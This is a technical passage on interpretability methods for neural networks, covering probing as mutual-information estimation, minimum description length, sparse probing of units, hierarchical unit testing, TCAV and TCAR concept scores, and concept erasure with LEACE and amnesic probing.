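Control tasks favour simple classifiers, but Pimentel and colleagues argue that the most accurate classifier is always the best one. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the property T. For any classifier q,

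I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the concept without the representation, which is 1 bit if the concept is a balanced yes-or-no one. H_q(T | R) is the classifier's average loss, the mean of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. For such a concept, a loss of 0.2 bits means the layer holds at least 0.8 bits of information about it. A better classifier, however complicated, brings the estimate closer to the true value.

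This argument is right if the question is only what information is present, but then the answer is nearly the same for every layer. Processing a picture can't add information about a concept. And if no two pictures produce the same activation vector, a perfect classifier could identify the picture from its activations and look up whether it shows the concept, even in an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and recommend studying how easily a classifier can extract the information, but they don't define a measure of ease.

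Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do define one. Imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. In the "online" version, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any help. Both sides train the same classifier on them, use it to shorten the message for the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

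L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability from a classifier trained on the first i blocks.

Sending 320 crosswalk labels without a classifier takes 320 bits. Suppose we send the first 20 labels this way, then use successive classifiers to send blocks of 20, 40, 80 and 160. If the classifiers for one layer give the correct labels typical probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, the total is about 50 bits. If those for another layer give 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, it is about 93 bits. The final classifiers are equally good, but the concept is easier to learn from the layer with the 50-bit total.

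A "variational" version charges for the classifier's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | activations)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights that both sides agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term is the number of bits needed to move from α to β, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. A classifier with many precisely tuned weights takes many bits to describe, even if it fits the labels well.

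Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with both versions. On ELMo's input vectors, a large neural network was 96.3% accurate on the random tags and 93.7% accurate on the real ones. But the random tags took 302,000 bits to transmit with the online code, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten classifier designs, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order eight times, while ranking them by description length never did.

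The measure also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. For parts of speech, accuracy on ELMo's first layer was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the online code needed 192,000 and 294,000 bits respectively. But on a task about which phrases refer to the same thing, the second trained layer needed fewer bits than the random one with the online code and slightly more with the variational code. For a 64-unit layer, the online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary classifier. With just 320 labels, its total will depend on their order, so it makes sense to average over several orders.

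Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead restrict the classifiers that count. They choose a family V, such as all linear classifiers, and define the usable information from X to Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without X. For example, an encrypted message in principle holds as much information as the original text, but almost none that a reader without the key can use. Decrypting it creates usable information, and a network's layers can do the same by turning pixels into activations that let a linear classifier detect crosswalks.

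If the best linear classifier for a balanced concept has a loss of 0.9 bits on the raw pixels and 0.2 bits on the layer, the network has raised the linearly usable information about the concept from 0.1 to 0.8 bits. The researcher should estimate the losses on test rows, because a flexible family of classifiers can overfit a small training set. The result also depends on the family, so the researcher has to choose it before seeing the scores.

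*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to the usable information a layer provides beyond what another variable already provides. For crosswalks, that variable could be the scene. The researcher trains one classifier on the network's scene answer alone and another on the scene answer plus the 64 activations. The drop in loss from the first classifier to the second measures what the activations add about crosswalks once the scene is known.

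## Finding how many units carry the concept

A linear classifier that recognises crosswalks with 94% accuracy from all 64 units may rely on one unit, a handful, or most of the layer. "How many units carry the concept" can mean how many are enough to recognise it or how many contain information about it. If ten units are exact copies of a perfect crosswalk detector, any one of them is enough, but all ten contain the information. Most procedures estimate how many units are enough. Finding all the units that contain the information is harder, because once a classifier has one of the copies, adding the other nine doesn't improve its accuracy.

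### Adding units until the score levels off

The simplest procedure starts with the linear classifier trained on the whole layer. The researcher ranks the units by absolute weight, keeps the top F, and trains a new classifier on those units alone. Repeating this for increasing values of F gives a curve of test accuracy against the number of units. The point where the curve levels off is an estimate of how many units are enough.

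Fong and Vedaldi did this in 2018 for AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 filters. Their images came from BRODEN, a collection of more than 60,000 pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, grouped into scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. They tested the classifiers on two tasks. In classification, a classifier used each filter's average activation to predict whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image. In segmentation, it predicted which pixels belonged to the concept. The segmentation score was the area where the predicted and true regions overlapped, divided by the total area they covered.

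In classification, accuracy for most categories levelled off by 50 filters, about a fifth of the layer. Scenes came close to their best accuracy with about 15 filters, far fewer than materials needed. In segmentation, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The number of filters needed therefore depends on both the concept and the task.

These are averages over whole categories, and a single concept may need far more or far fewer. In segmentation, performance on materials and parts peaked and then fell as the classifier was given more filters, although it could have ignored the extra ones by giving them a weight of zero. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that training became less stable with more weights to adjust. The ninth filter may well have held useful information about a material that the classifier failed to learn. If a curve falls after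 its peak, it is worth adding training examples or a stronger penalty on the weights before taking a filter count from it.

These filters also aren't exclusive to one concept. As described earlier, some filters are the best single match for many concepts. In the classification task, a substantial share of filters in every layer weren't the best match for any concept. Fong and Vedaldi think these filters probably don't help to detect anything very distinctive, but a filter that is never the best single match could still be useful in combination with others for many concepts. Because concepts share units, adding up the number each concept needs doesn't give the total the layer needs. For example, ten concepts that need 20 units each may fit into a layer of 64.

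The curve also depends on how the units are ranked. In the earlier example, unit 1 responded to both crosswalks and brightness, and unit 2 responded only to brightness. The classifier needs both units for a perfect score. Ranking by weight keeps both, because their weights were equally large. Ranking by the difference between average activations with and without the concept would put unit 2 last, because its difference is zero. The researcher should rescale all units to the same spread before ranking by weight.

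Fong and Vedaldi found that a filter's weight correlated significantly with how well it performed alone for 82% of the segmentation concepts in the last convolutional layer. But they set negative weights to zero before calculating the correlation, so the result doesn't cover filters that help through a negative weight, as unit 2 does.

The top-ranked units should also do better than a random set of the same size. If 15 random units score nearly as well as the top 15, the concept is spread so widely that the ranking hardly matters. *HINT* (2022) made this comparison for classifiers that locate birds in photographs, using the top 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of units. It ranked units by Shapley value, which is the average improvement from adding a unit to a group of other units, taken over all possible groups. The top-ranked units did better than random ones, and units worked more independently in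 VGG16 than in ResNet50 and Inception v3.

With only 80 test pictures, the curve will be jagged, so it is better to average it over repeated splits, ranking the units again on the training rows of each split. It is also better to decide in advance when the curve counts as having levelled off. A reasonable rule is to take the smallest F whose average accuracy is within one point of the full layer's.

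### Searching for the best few units

The best group of three isn't necessarily the three top-ranked units. A 64-unit layer has 41,664 groups of three, and a computer can train a classifier on every one of them, but it has about 151 billion groups of ten, which is too many to try. The training score of the best of the 41,664 groups will also be partly due to luck, so only the group's score on the test rows is a fair measure of it.

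In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched language models for small groups of units that carry a concept. They used sparse probing, which limits a linear classifier to at most k units, and varied k. They looked for more than 100 properties of text in seven models from the Pythia family, whose dense layers have between 2,048 and 16,384 units.

They recommend choosing the units in different ways for different purposes. The fastest is to pick those with the largest difference in average activation. To get a whole curve, they train a classifier on many units, drop the ones with the smallest weights, retrain, and repeat. For small k, they use an optimisation algorithm that provably finds the best group. To save time, though, they discard units with small differences in average activation before applying either of the last two methods. The proof therefore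 covers only the remaining units, and they would already have discarded a unit like the one that measured only brightness. With 64 units, this shortcut is unnecessary.

Gurnee and colleagues included the phrase "social security" among their concepts. The positive examples were short texts ending in the phrase, and the negatives ended in word pairs that shared only one of its words. For this and 20 similar phrases, many single units separated the two sets almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same units also activated for many unrelated phrases. The single-unit classifiers had done well because the negatives included none of these phrases. The sum of three units' activations from the same layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed, because each unit responded to different unrelated phrases and few of those phrases activated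 all three strongly.

One unit in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", among many other things. Its strongest activations would not have revealed this, because 16 of the top 20 in a sample of 10 billion tokens were on German words starting with "Schönhe".

When one unit does badly and three do well, the reason may be something other than sharing. The concept may be a union of narrower ones. Gurnee and colleagues found units for particular sports, and a classifier for "athlete" could combine them. Each athlete's name would then activate only one of the units, which is easy to check. The concept may also be an intersection. A classifier for living female soccer players might combine a unit for living people, one for women and one for soccer. These units fire together on the positive examples, as the units for "social security" do, so how often they fire together doesn't distinguish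 an intersection from a shared concept.

A few units were not enough to detect some concepts. A classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones kept getting more accurate until it used about 1,024 units, when it reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it was detecting a general reaction to unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

Accuracy can level off before all the units that carry the concept have been included. If three units already classify every test example correctly, a fourth can't raise the accuracy, but it may widen the gap between positive and negative examples and make the concept easier for later layers to use. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also plotted the classifier's loss for the phrases. The loss fell steadily as they added units, then stopped falling quite suddenly. They suggest that the number of units at this point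 may be closer to the number in which the network represents a phrase.

They also checked whether counting units makes sense. They multiplied the activations by random matrices, so that each new number mixed all the units, and looked for the best single predictors among these mixtures. The original units were better predictors. If the mixtures had done just as well, "three units" would have been an arbitrary way to describe the result.

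A count from one network doesn't apply to another. Larger Pythia models represented concepts in fewer units on average, but the number hardly changed for parts of speech and the phrases. For some very simple properties of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest units, possibly because a large model can divide a property like "all capitals" among separate units for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

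Later work confirms that a few units can often predict a concept, but not that only the selected units can. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-tested units that earlier research had linked to hallucinations, or false statements that a language model presents as fact. Detection worked again in new models and on new data. But in tests on Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected units correlated strongly with other candidates (above 0.7 in absolute value). Resampling the data changed some of the selected units, and sparse and dense classifiers ranked the units quite differently.

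*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that single units don't represent word pairs cleanly, which fits the result for "social security". It also warns that a sparse classifier can be accurate even when the units it uses don't represent the concept. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 units are enough to control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects. Reading a concept could take more or fewer units than controlling the output.

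### Requiring several units to fire together

A simpler way to combine units is to count the concept as present only when every unit in a group is active. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, tried this on the 64-unit scene layer, hoping to reduce stray activations. The table gives some of their results for "skyscraper", counting a unit as active if its activation is above zero. The last column gives the accuracy calculated from the two rates for equal numbers of pictures with and without skyscrapers, as before.

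| Units that must all be active | Target rate | Non-target rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 72.2% |
| 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 64.1% |
| 63 | 94.4% | 51.6% | 71.4% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 80.3% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 83.2% |
| 26, 54 and 63 | 81.1% | 16.8% | 82.2% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 83.7% |

Adding a unit to the group can only remove pictures from those that count as skyscrapers, so neither rate can rise. Requiring all four units instead of unit 22 alone cuts the non-target rate from 54.9% to 13.1%, but it lowers the target rate from 99.4% to 80.6%.

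Most of that loss comes from unit 26. Adding it to units 22, 54 and 63 removes 16 points of stray activations but also almost 15 points of correct ones, so accuracy rises by only half a point. Adding it helps more when skyscrapers are rare. If one picture in 100 shows a skyscraper, about one in 31 of the pictures that activate the other three units will show one, compared with one in 17 for all four, so most detections are still wrong.

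Unit 63 is active for 94.4% of skyscrapers, yet units 22 and 63 are active together for 96.9%, which is impossible if both rates come from the same pictures. The groups were probably tested on a different, larger set, because their target rates all correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 917, while unit 22's rate corresponds to 155 out of 156. Comparisons between groups should be sound, but comparisons between a group and a single unit are approximate.

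The units also tend to activate on the same wrong pictures. Unit 22 activates on about 55% of all pictures without skyscrapers, but on 78% of those that activate both unit 54 and unit 63. Perhaps all three units respond to buildings or open sky. An extra unit helps most when its false activations differ from those of the other units, as they did for "social security".

This rule rejects a picture if any one unit is inactive, however strongly the others fire, whereas a weighted sum can still accept it. The linear classifier for the whole layer recognised skyscrapers with 97.4% accuracy. To find out how close the four units can come to that, the researcher would have to train a linear classifier on those four alone. The researcher could also raise the threshold. Requiring each of the four units to exceed 20% of its maximum lowers the non-target rate to 0.9%, but Dalal and colleagues don't give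 the target rate at that threshold, so we don't know how many skyscraper pictures the stricter rule misses.

Dalal and colleagues could not try every group. Each of the 64 units is either in a group or not, which gives 2⁶⁴ possible groups, or about 18 billion billion. A computer that checked a million groups per second would need about 585,000 years, or about 36 years if it left out the 14 units that never fired for the scene photographs. The researchers instead took the three best labels for each unit from concept induction and combined units whose labels had related meanings. They kept the groups with a target rate above 80%, which the group of four only just reached. This makes the search manageable, but it misses any group whose members have unrelated labels. The weights of a whole-layer classifier can help find such groups.

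Dalal and colleagues also use a group's non-target rate as an "error margin", which has the same problem as it does for single units. They tested whether these rates were lower on ADE20K photographs than on web pictures, using 33 units and groups at four thresholds each. For units 0 and 63, which together indicate "building", the rate fell from 43.4% to 11.5%. Of the 132 comparisons, 72 were statistically significant. They then tested the significant comparisons together and found p < 0.000001, but this adds little because they had already selected the comparisons that favoured their hypothesis.

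### Units that duplicate each other

Suppose units 1 and 2 both have an activation of 1 for every crosswalk and 0 for everything else, and no other unit responds to crosswalks. If the researcher removes either unit and retrains the classifier, the score stays at 100%, because the other unit carries the same information. Testing the units one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, but removing both brings the score down to 50%.

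Duplicate units also distort the ranking by weight. A classifier with a penalty on large weights divides the weight equally among identical units, because an equal split minimizes the total penalty. With ten copies of a perfect detector, each gets a tenth of the weight, and a mediocre unit without any copies may rank above all of them. A sparse classifier instead gives all the weight to one copy and leaves out the other nine.

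For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeatedly finding the best few units, deleting them from the table of activations, and searching again among the rest. If the best five units give 94% and the remaining 59 still give 93%, the concept is clearly present outside those five. Continuing until the score is close to chance gives an estimate of how many units carry the concept. But the score may never get that low, because some units may respond to things that often accompany crosswalks, such as traffic lights.

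### Testing from the whole layer down

Repeated removal doesn't measure how likely it is that a unit was selected by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, a four-step method that limits this risk and handles duplicates by testing groups of units before single units.

1. Build a tree of units. The distance between two units is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the correlation between their activations, so duplicates are at distance 0. Starting with single units, the program keeps merging the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups by their least correlated pair. The whole layer ends up at the top of the tree and the single units at the bottom. Units that never vary have no correlations, so they must be left out.
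2. Test the group at the top, and then work down. For each group C, the test asks whether its activations carry information about a target Y beyond what the other units already provide.
3. Count a group as informative only if its p-value is at most α|C|/M. Here |C| is the number of units in the group, M is the number in the tree, and α is the accepted risk of error, such as 0.05.
4. Test the two halves of a group only if the group itself passed.

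The test in step 2 compares leftovers. One regression predicts Y from the units outside the group, and another predicts the activation S of each unit j in the group from the same outside units. For every example i, the program multiplies the two prediction errors:

Tᵢⱼ = (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)(Sᵢⱼ − Ŝᵢⱼ)

Ŷ and Ŝ are the predictions. If unit j adds nothing to the prediction of Y, its errors are unrelated to the errors in Y, and the products average about zero. The test statistic is the largest value of √n |T̄ⱼ| / σⱼ in the group, where n is the number of examples, T̄ⱼ is the average product for unit j and σⱼ is the standard deviation of its products. Comparing this value with simulated random ones gives the p-value. When one of two duplicate units is tested alone, the other predicts it perfectly, so there are no errors to test. When the group contains both, the units outside can't predict them, and the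 test can detect the pair.

With 50 units and α = 0.05, the whole layer has to reach p ≤ 0.05, a group of ten p ≤ 0.01, and a single unit p ≤ 0.001. These thresholds keep the chance of even one false result in the whole tree at or below 5%. The first false result on any branch occurs at an uninformative group that is either at the top of the tree or directly below an informative group. Such groups never overlap, so their sizes add up to at most M and their thresholds to at most α. This argument requires valid p-values and separate data for building the tree and running the tests.

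The paper tests CUTTIE on artificial DNA sequences. Each of 32 units detected one of 32 short patterns, and each pattern was present in 30% of the sequences. Half of the patterns affected the target. CUTTIE's rate of false results stayed close to 5% in all the simulations, each repeated 200 times. It needed the most sequences to detect single units, which face the strictest threshold, but with 2,000 or more sequences it found nearly all of them in the simplest setting.

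When some irrelevant patterns often occurred alongside relevant ones, testing each unit without regard to the others almost always produced false results in large samples. Testing each unit given all the others avoided this but had trouble with duplicates. In one simulation, the two units in each of four pairs detected patterns with a correlation of 0.9 and disagreed in only about 4% of sequences. With 200 sequences, half of them used to build CUTTIE's tree, only about four were left that could show what one unit added to its partner. CUTTIE traced the information to almost every pair at all sample sizes, while the test of each unit given all the others needed at least 2,000 sequences. CUTTIE was no better at telling the two members of a pair apart, since it applies the same threshold to single units.

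The simulations also included a ranking of units by their average score, which nearly always selected at least one irrelevant unit. This ranking didn't use the target, so the result isn't evidence about rankings by classifier weight. The simulated units were also unusually simple, with one pattern each, and the paper doesn't test the method on layers where many concepts share the same units.

The paper's example with real data is a network that predicts how accessible stretches of zebrafish DNA are in 12 types of cell. CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units in the network's five convolutional layers, with at most a 2.5% chance of selecting any unit falsely. Many of these units responded to DNA patterns that biologists already associate with the relevant cells. That is encouraging, but only the selected units were checked for known patterns, so the other 240 might have matched just as often.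 The tests also used relevance scores, which measure how much each unit contributes to the output, instead of activations. The number of selected units is not the number that carry information about the cells, because a unit can fail the test if its information is also available elsewhere in its layer or if its effect is too weak to detect in the sample.

### From prediction targets to concepts

In the simulations and the DNA example, Y was a quantity for the network to predict. The paper doesn't test replacing Y with a concept label, such as 1 for crosswalk and 0 for no crosswalk. Nothing in the procedure rules this out, since the procedure needs only a trained network, a score for each unit and a valid test.

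For the 64-unit layer, the researcher could build the tree from the 1,370 scene photographs, because this step needs no concept labels, and keep all 400 crosswalk examples for the tests. If a group of three units passed but none of its members did, the researcher could conclude that the group carries information about crosswalks that the rest of the layer lacks, but not which member matters. If only the whole layer passed, the information might be duplicated in distant parts of the tree, or the sample might be too small to locate it.

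A unit can pass without responding to crosswalks. The unit that measured only brightness would pass because it helps to interpret the unit next to it. Comparing its average activation with and without crosswalks would show that it doesn't respond to them.

The main risk is that the regressions predict the label or the activations poorly from the other units. The leftover errors can then be correlated for that reason alone, and uninformative units will pass. To check for this, the researcher can make an artificial label by adding random noise to the activations of a few chosen units and marking the highest half of the results as positive. The procedure should select the chosen units, or small groups that contain them, and rarely anything else.

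## Testing whether the network uses the concept

The language network BERT turns each word into an activation vector and predicts words from these vectors. A linear classifier can predict from a word's vector whether the word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed 36 directions from the vectors, after which linear classifiers did no better than always giving the more common answer. BERT then predicted words with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 94.0% before. The concept could be decoded from the vectors, but BERT's predictions did not depend on it at this point in the network.

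The result was very different for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. A linear classifier identified them with 92% accuracy, and removing this information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across all six properties in the study, a classifier's accuracy hardly correlated with the drop in word prediction accuracy after removal, although six properties are too few to be conclusive.

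A network may use information that a classifier can't recover from its activations, although Elazar and colleagues assume otherwise. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In a middle layer, swapping in activations from another picture changed the network's count, even though classifiers could recover little about the count from those activations. The tests below are therefore worth running even when the whole-layer score is low.

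### A small step along the concept direction

The gentlest test moves an activation vector slightly towards the concept and measures how the output responds. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the measure mentioned earlier, for this purpose. Let zₖ(h) be the network's score for class k, before it converts scores into probabilities, and let v be the CAV, rescaled to a length of 1. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is the directional derivative

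S(h) = lim [zₖ(h + εv) − zₖ(h)] / ε = ∇zₖ(h)·v

as the step ε shrinks to zero. The gradient ∇zₖ(h) lists how fast the score rises with each unit's activation. If it is (2, −1) for some photograph and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score summarises a whole class:

TCAV = (inputs of class k with S(h) > 0) / (all inputs of class k)

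If 70 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.7. Only the sign counts, so 70 tiny effects give the same score as 70 large ones.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV. To filter out meaningless results, Kim and colleagues typically retrain the CAV 500 times, each time with new random negatives, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

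But the test has a weakness, because the positives stay the same in every run. Even if they were 50 random pictures, the 500 CAVs would share whatever those 50 happen to have in common, and their average score could easily differ from 0.5. A stricter test repeats the procedure with many random sets in place of the positives. The real concept's score should differ clearly from the scores of these random sets.

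In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) report TCAV scores for networks that classify photographs of celebrities as blond or non-blond. Over 99% of the blond people wore no necktie, so a network could learn to treat neckties as evidence of non-blond hair. The researchers trained 30 CAVs for "necktie" in each of five layers of three networks. With CAVs computed from class averages, the TCAV score for the non-blond class was 1.000 in all 15 layers. With SVM CAVs, the score ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, and in three layers it did not differ significantly from 0.5.

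A steady score of 1.000 doesn't prove that the networks use the concept of a necktie. Men wear most neckties, so the average difference between pictures with and without one probably also points towards men, and the networks may be responding to the men.

In one layer of the Inception network, the SVM score had a mean of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507, which is consistent with 16 runs scoring 1 and 14 scoring 0. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) attribute such jumps to counting only the sign of each sensitivity. They replace each all-or-nothing vote with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets its steepness, so a sensitivity near zero counts as about half a vote. They also dispute Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to divide the negatives among several runs. With smooth votes, one CAV trained on all the examples can match the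 average of several runs without varying more.

Tests with a known answer have given mixed results. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them and varied how often the caption matched the picture. A network that relies on captions should fail when they are missing, and the TCAV scores tracked this failure closely. *Cause and Effect* (2021) also used captioned pictures, but deliberately tested a contradictory pair, the caption "cat" and the class "dog". The sensitivity was positive for every sample, which would mean that the word "cat" counted as evidence for a dog. That seems implausible, although training data can't guarantee what a network learns.

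### When the layer feeds the output scores directly

In many networks, the last dense layer before the output feeds the class scores through nothing but a weighted sum:

zₖ(h) = wₖ·h + bₖ

Here wₖ contains the weights from the layer's units to class k. A step along v then changes the score by

wₖ·(h + εv) − wₖ·h = ε(wₖ·v)

and dividing by ε gives S = wₖ·v. The activation vector h has dropped out, so every input has the same sensitivity. If wₖ·v is positive, the TCAV score is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Aslam and colleagues state this as a theorem. It also explains the jumps in Inception, because the layer in question reaches the class scores through average pooling and a weighted sum, both of which are linear. Each CAV could score only 0 or 1.

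A TCAV score of 1 in such a layer therefore shows only that wₖ·v is positive. This can be computed without any photographs once the CAV is known, so testing a hundred of them adds no evidence. Reporting wₖ·v itself for every class is more informative. If it were 2 for all ten scenes, every TCAV score would be 1, but a step along v would raise all the class scores equally and leave the network's answer unchanged.

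Probabilities behave differently because each one depends on all the scores. The usual formula is pₖ = e^zₖ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ, and its slope along v is

pₖ [wₖ·v − Σⱼ pⱼ(wⱼ·v)]

A class gains probability only if its sensitivity exceeds the average over all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose the sensitivity wₖ·v is 3 for "highway", 2 for "street" and 0 for "kitchen". For a photograph with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 1.5, so the step makes "street" more probable. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, the average is 2.4, so the step makes "street" less probable and "highway" more probable. The TCAV score for "street" can therefore lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The class with the largest wₖ·v always scores 1 and the one with the smallest always scores 0, so with two classes these are the only possible scores.

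### How often the class and the concept overlap

A concept activation region has no single direction to step along, so Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with an overlap:

TCAR = (inputs of class k inside the concept's region) / (all inputs of class k)

If the region for "crosswalk" contains the activations of 80 of 100 street photographs, the TCAR score of "crosswalk" for "street" is 0.8. TCAR scores correlated with the share of each class that shows the concept, according to human annotations, at 1.00 for the digits, 0.99 for the heartbeats and 0.86 for the birds. The correlations for TCAV scores were only 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52.

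This comparison favours TCAR for a reason unrelated to whether the network uses the concept. An accurate concept classifier finds crosswalks in about as many street photographs as people do, so its TCAR score must be close to the annotated share. The calculation doesn't involve the weights after the layer, so the TCAR scores would stay the same even if we set all those weights to zero and the network gave the same answer to every picture. A network might also treat crosswalks as strong evidence for "street" although only 5% of street photographs contain one. The TCAR score would then be about 0.05, while the TCAV score could be 1.

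The same applies to the network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. Its TCAR scores link higher tumour grades with higher mortality, but patients with higher grades die more often, so any layer from which the grades can be decoded would give this result. TCAR describes how concepts and classes occur together in the data, as represented in the layer.

### Taking the direction out

Removing a concept is a larger change than a small step, and it can show how many of the network's answers depend on the concept. The simplest way is to subtract from each activation vector the part that lies along the concept direction v, which again has a length of 1:

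h′ = h − (h·v)v

In the first example with two units and six inputs, the concept direction was (1, 1), or (0.71, 0.71) after rescaling. Input B had the activations (3, 1). Its part along this direction is (2, 2), so projecting it out leaves (1, −1). After this removal, the two activations sum to zero for all six inputs, so a network whose next layer adds them computes the same value for every input. A network that subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 computes 3 − 1 = 2 for input B before the removal and 1 − (−1) = 2 after it. The concept classifier had the same score in both networks, but removing the concept direction affects only the network that adds the activations.

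The choice of direction to remove matters a great deal. In the table with crosswalks and brightness, the SVM's direction was (1, −1), and the difference between the averages was (1, 0). The table below shows what remains after removing each direction, and after applying a third method, LEACE.

| Brightness | Crosswalk | Original | (1, −1) removed | (1, 0) removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
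| 1 | present | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| 2 | present | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) | (2.5, 2) |
| 3 | present | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) | (0, 3) | (3.5, 3) |
| 1 | absent | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| 2 | absent | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (2.5, 2) |
| 3 | absent | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 3) | (3.5, 3) |

Removing the SVM's direction leaves a trace of the concept. The average activation is still higher with a crosswalk, and a new classifier gets 4 of 6 pictures right. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore uses iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats this on what remains until new classifiers do no better than chance. In the table, a second round would remove (1, 1) and leave (0, 0) for every picture, erasing the information about brightness along with the information about crosswalks.

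Removing the difference between the averages works in a single step, because it makes the two averages equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tried this on gender in word vectors. A single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and disturbed the similarities between other words less. But this method still erases everything unit 1 carried, including its share of the brightness.

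LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids this. Belrose and co-workers introduced it in *LEACE* (2023). For a single concept, the formula is

h′ = h − c [u·(h − μ)] / (u·c), with u = Σ⁻¹c

where c lists each unit's covariance with the concept label, μ is the average activation vector and Σ is the table of covariances between the units. The method uses one direction, u, to measure how much of the concept a vector contains, and another, c, to subtract it. In the table, u points along (1, −1), like the SVM's weights, and c along (1, 0), like the difference between the averages. Pictures with a crosswalk lose 0.5 from unit 1 and the others gain 0.5. Each pair with the same brightness becomes identical, and both units still register brightness.

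LEACE edits the layer's activations with a linear map and a shift. Of all such edits that leave the concept uncorrelated with every unit, it makes the smallest average squared change. After this edit, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this guarantee doesn't extend to AUC, so a linear score may still rank positives above negatives more often than chance.

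A classifier with a curved boundary can also detect traces of a concept that linear removal leaves behind. After the projection in the six-input example, inputs with the concept lie closer to (0, 0) than most of those without it, so a rule based on this distance classifies 5 of the 6 correctly. A later layer could use the same difference in distance. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method that hides concepts from curved classifiers too, but it hides them better only when it keeps fewer dimensions, which may remove other information.

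### Comparing the output before and after

Amnesic probing runs the rest of the network on the edited activations and measures how much performance drops. Elazar and colleagues added two controls. They removed the same number of random directions, to check that the damage came from the particular directions chosen. They also gave the network back the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the layers after the edited one. If performance recovers, the loss of that property can account for the damage.

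They used iterative projection, which removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors when the concept was grammatical relations, such as subject and object. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared the removal methods. The table gives the word prediction accuracy (%) after each removal, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets. Accuracy without any removal was 94.12%.

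| Removed property | Iterative projection | Class averages | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

With iterative projection, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those drops aren't evidence that BERT uses them. With the other two methods, which removed at most 45 directions, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal. The conclusion that BERT uses these properties still holds, but the effects are much smaller than the original study suggested.

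The result for phrase beginnings is less vulnerable to this problem, because a method that removes too much can cause a drop in accuracy but is very unlikely to hide one. But the finding depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its training, removing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%.

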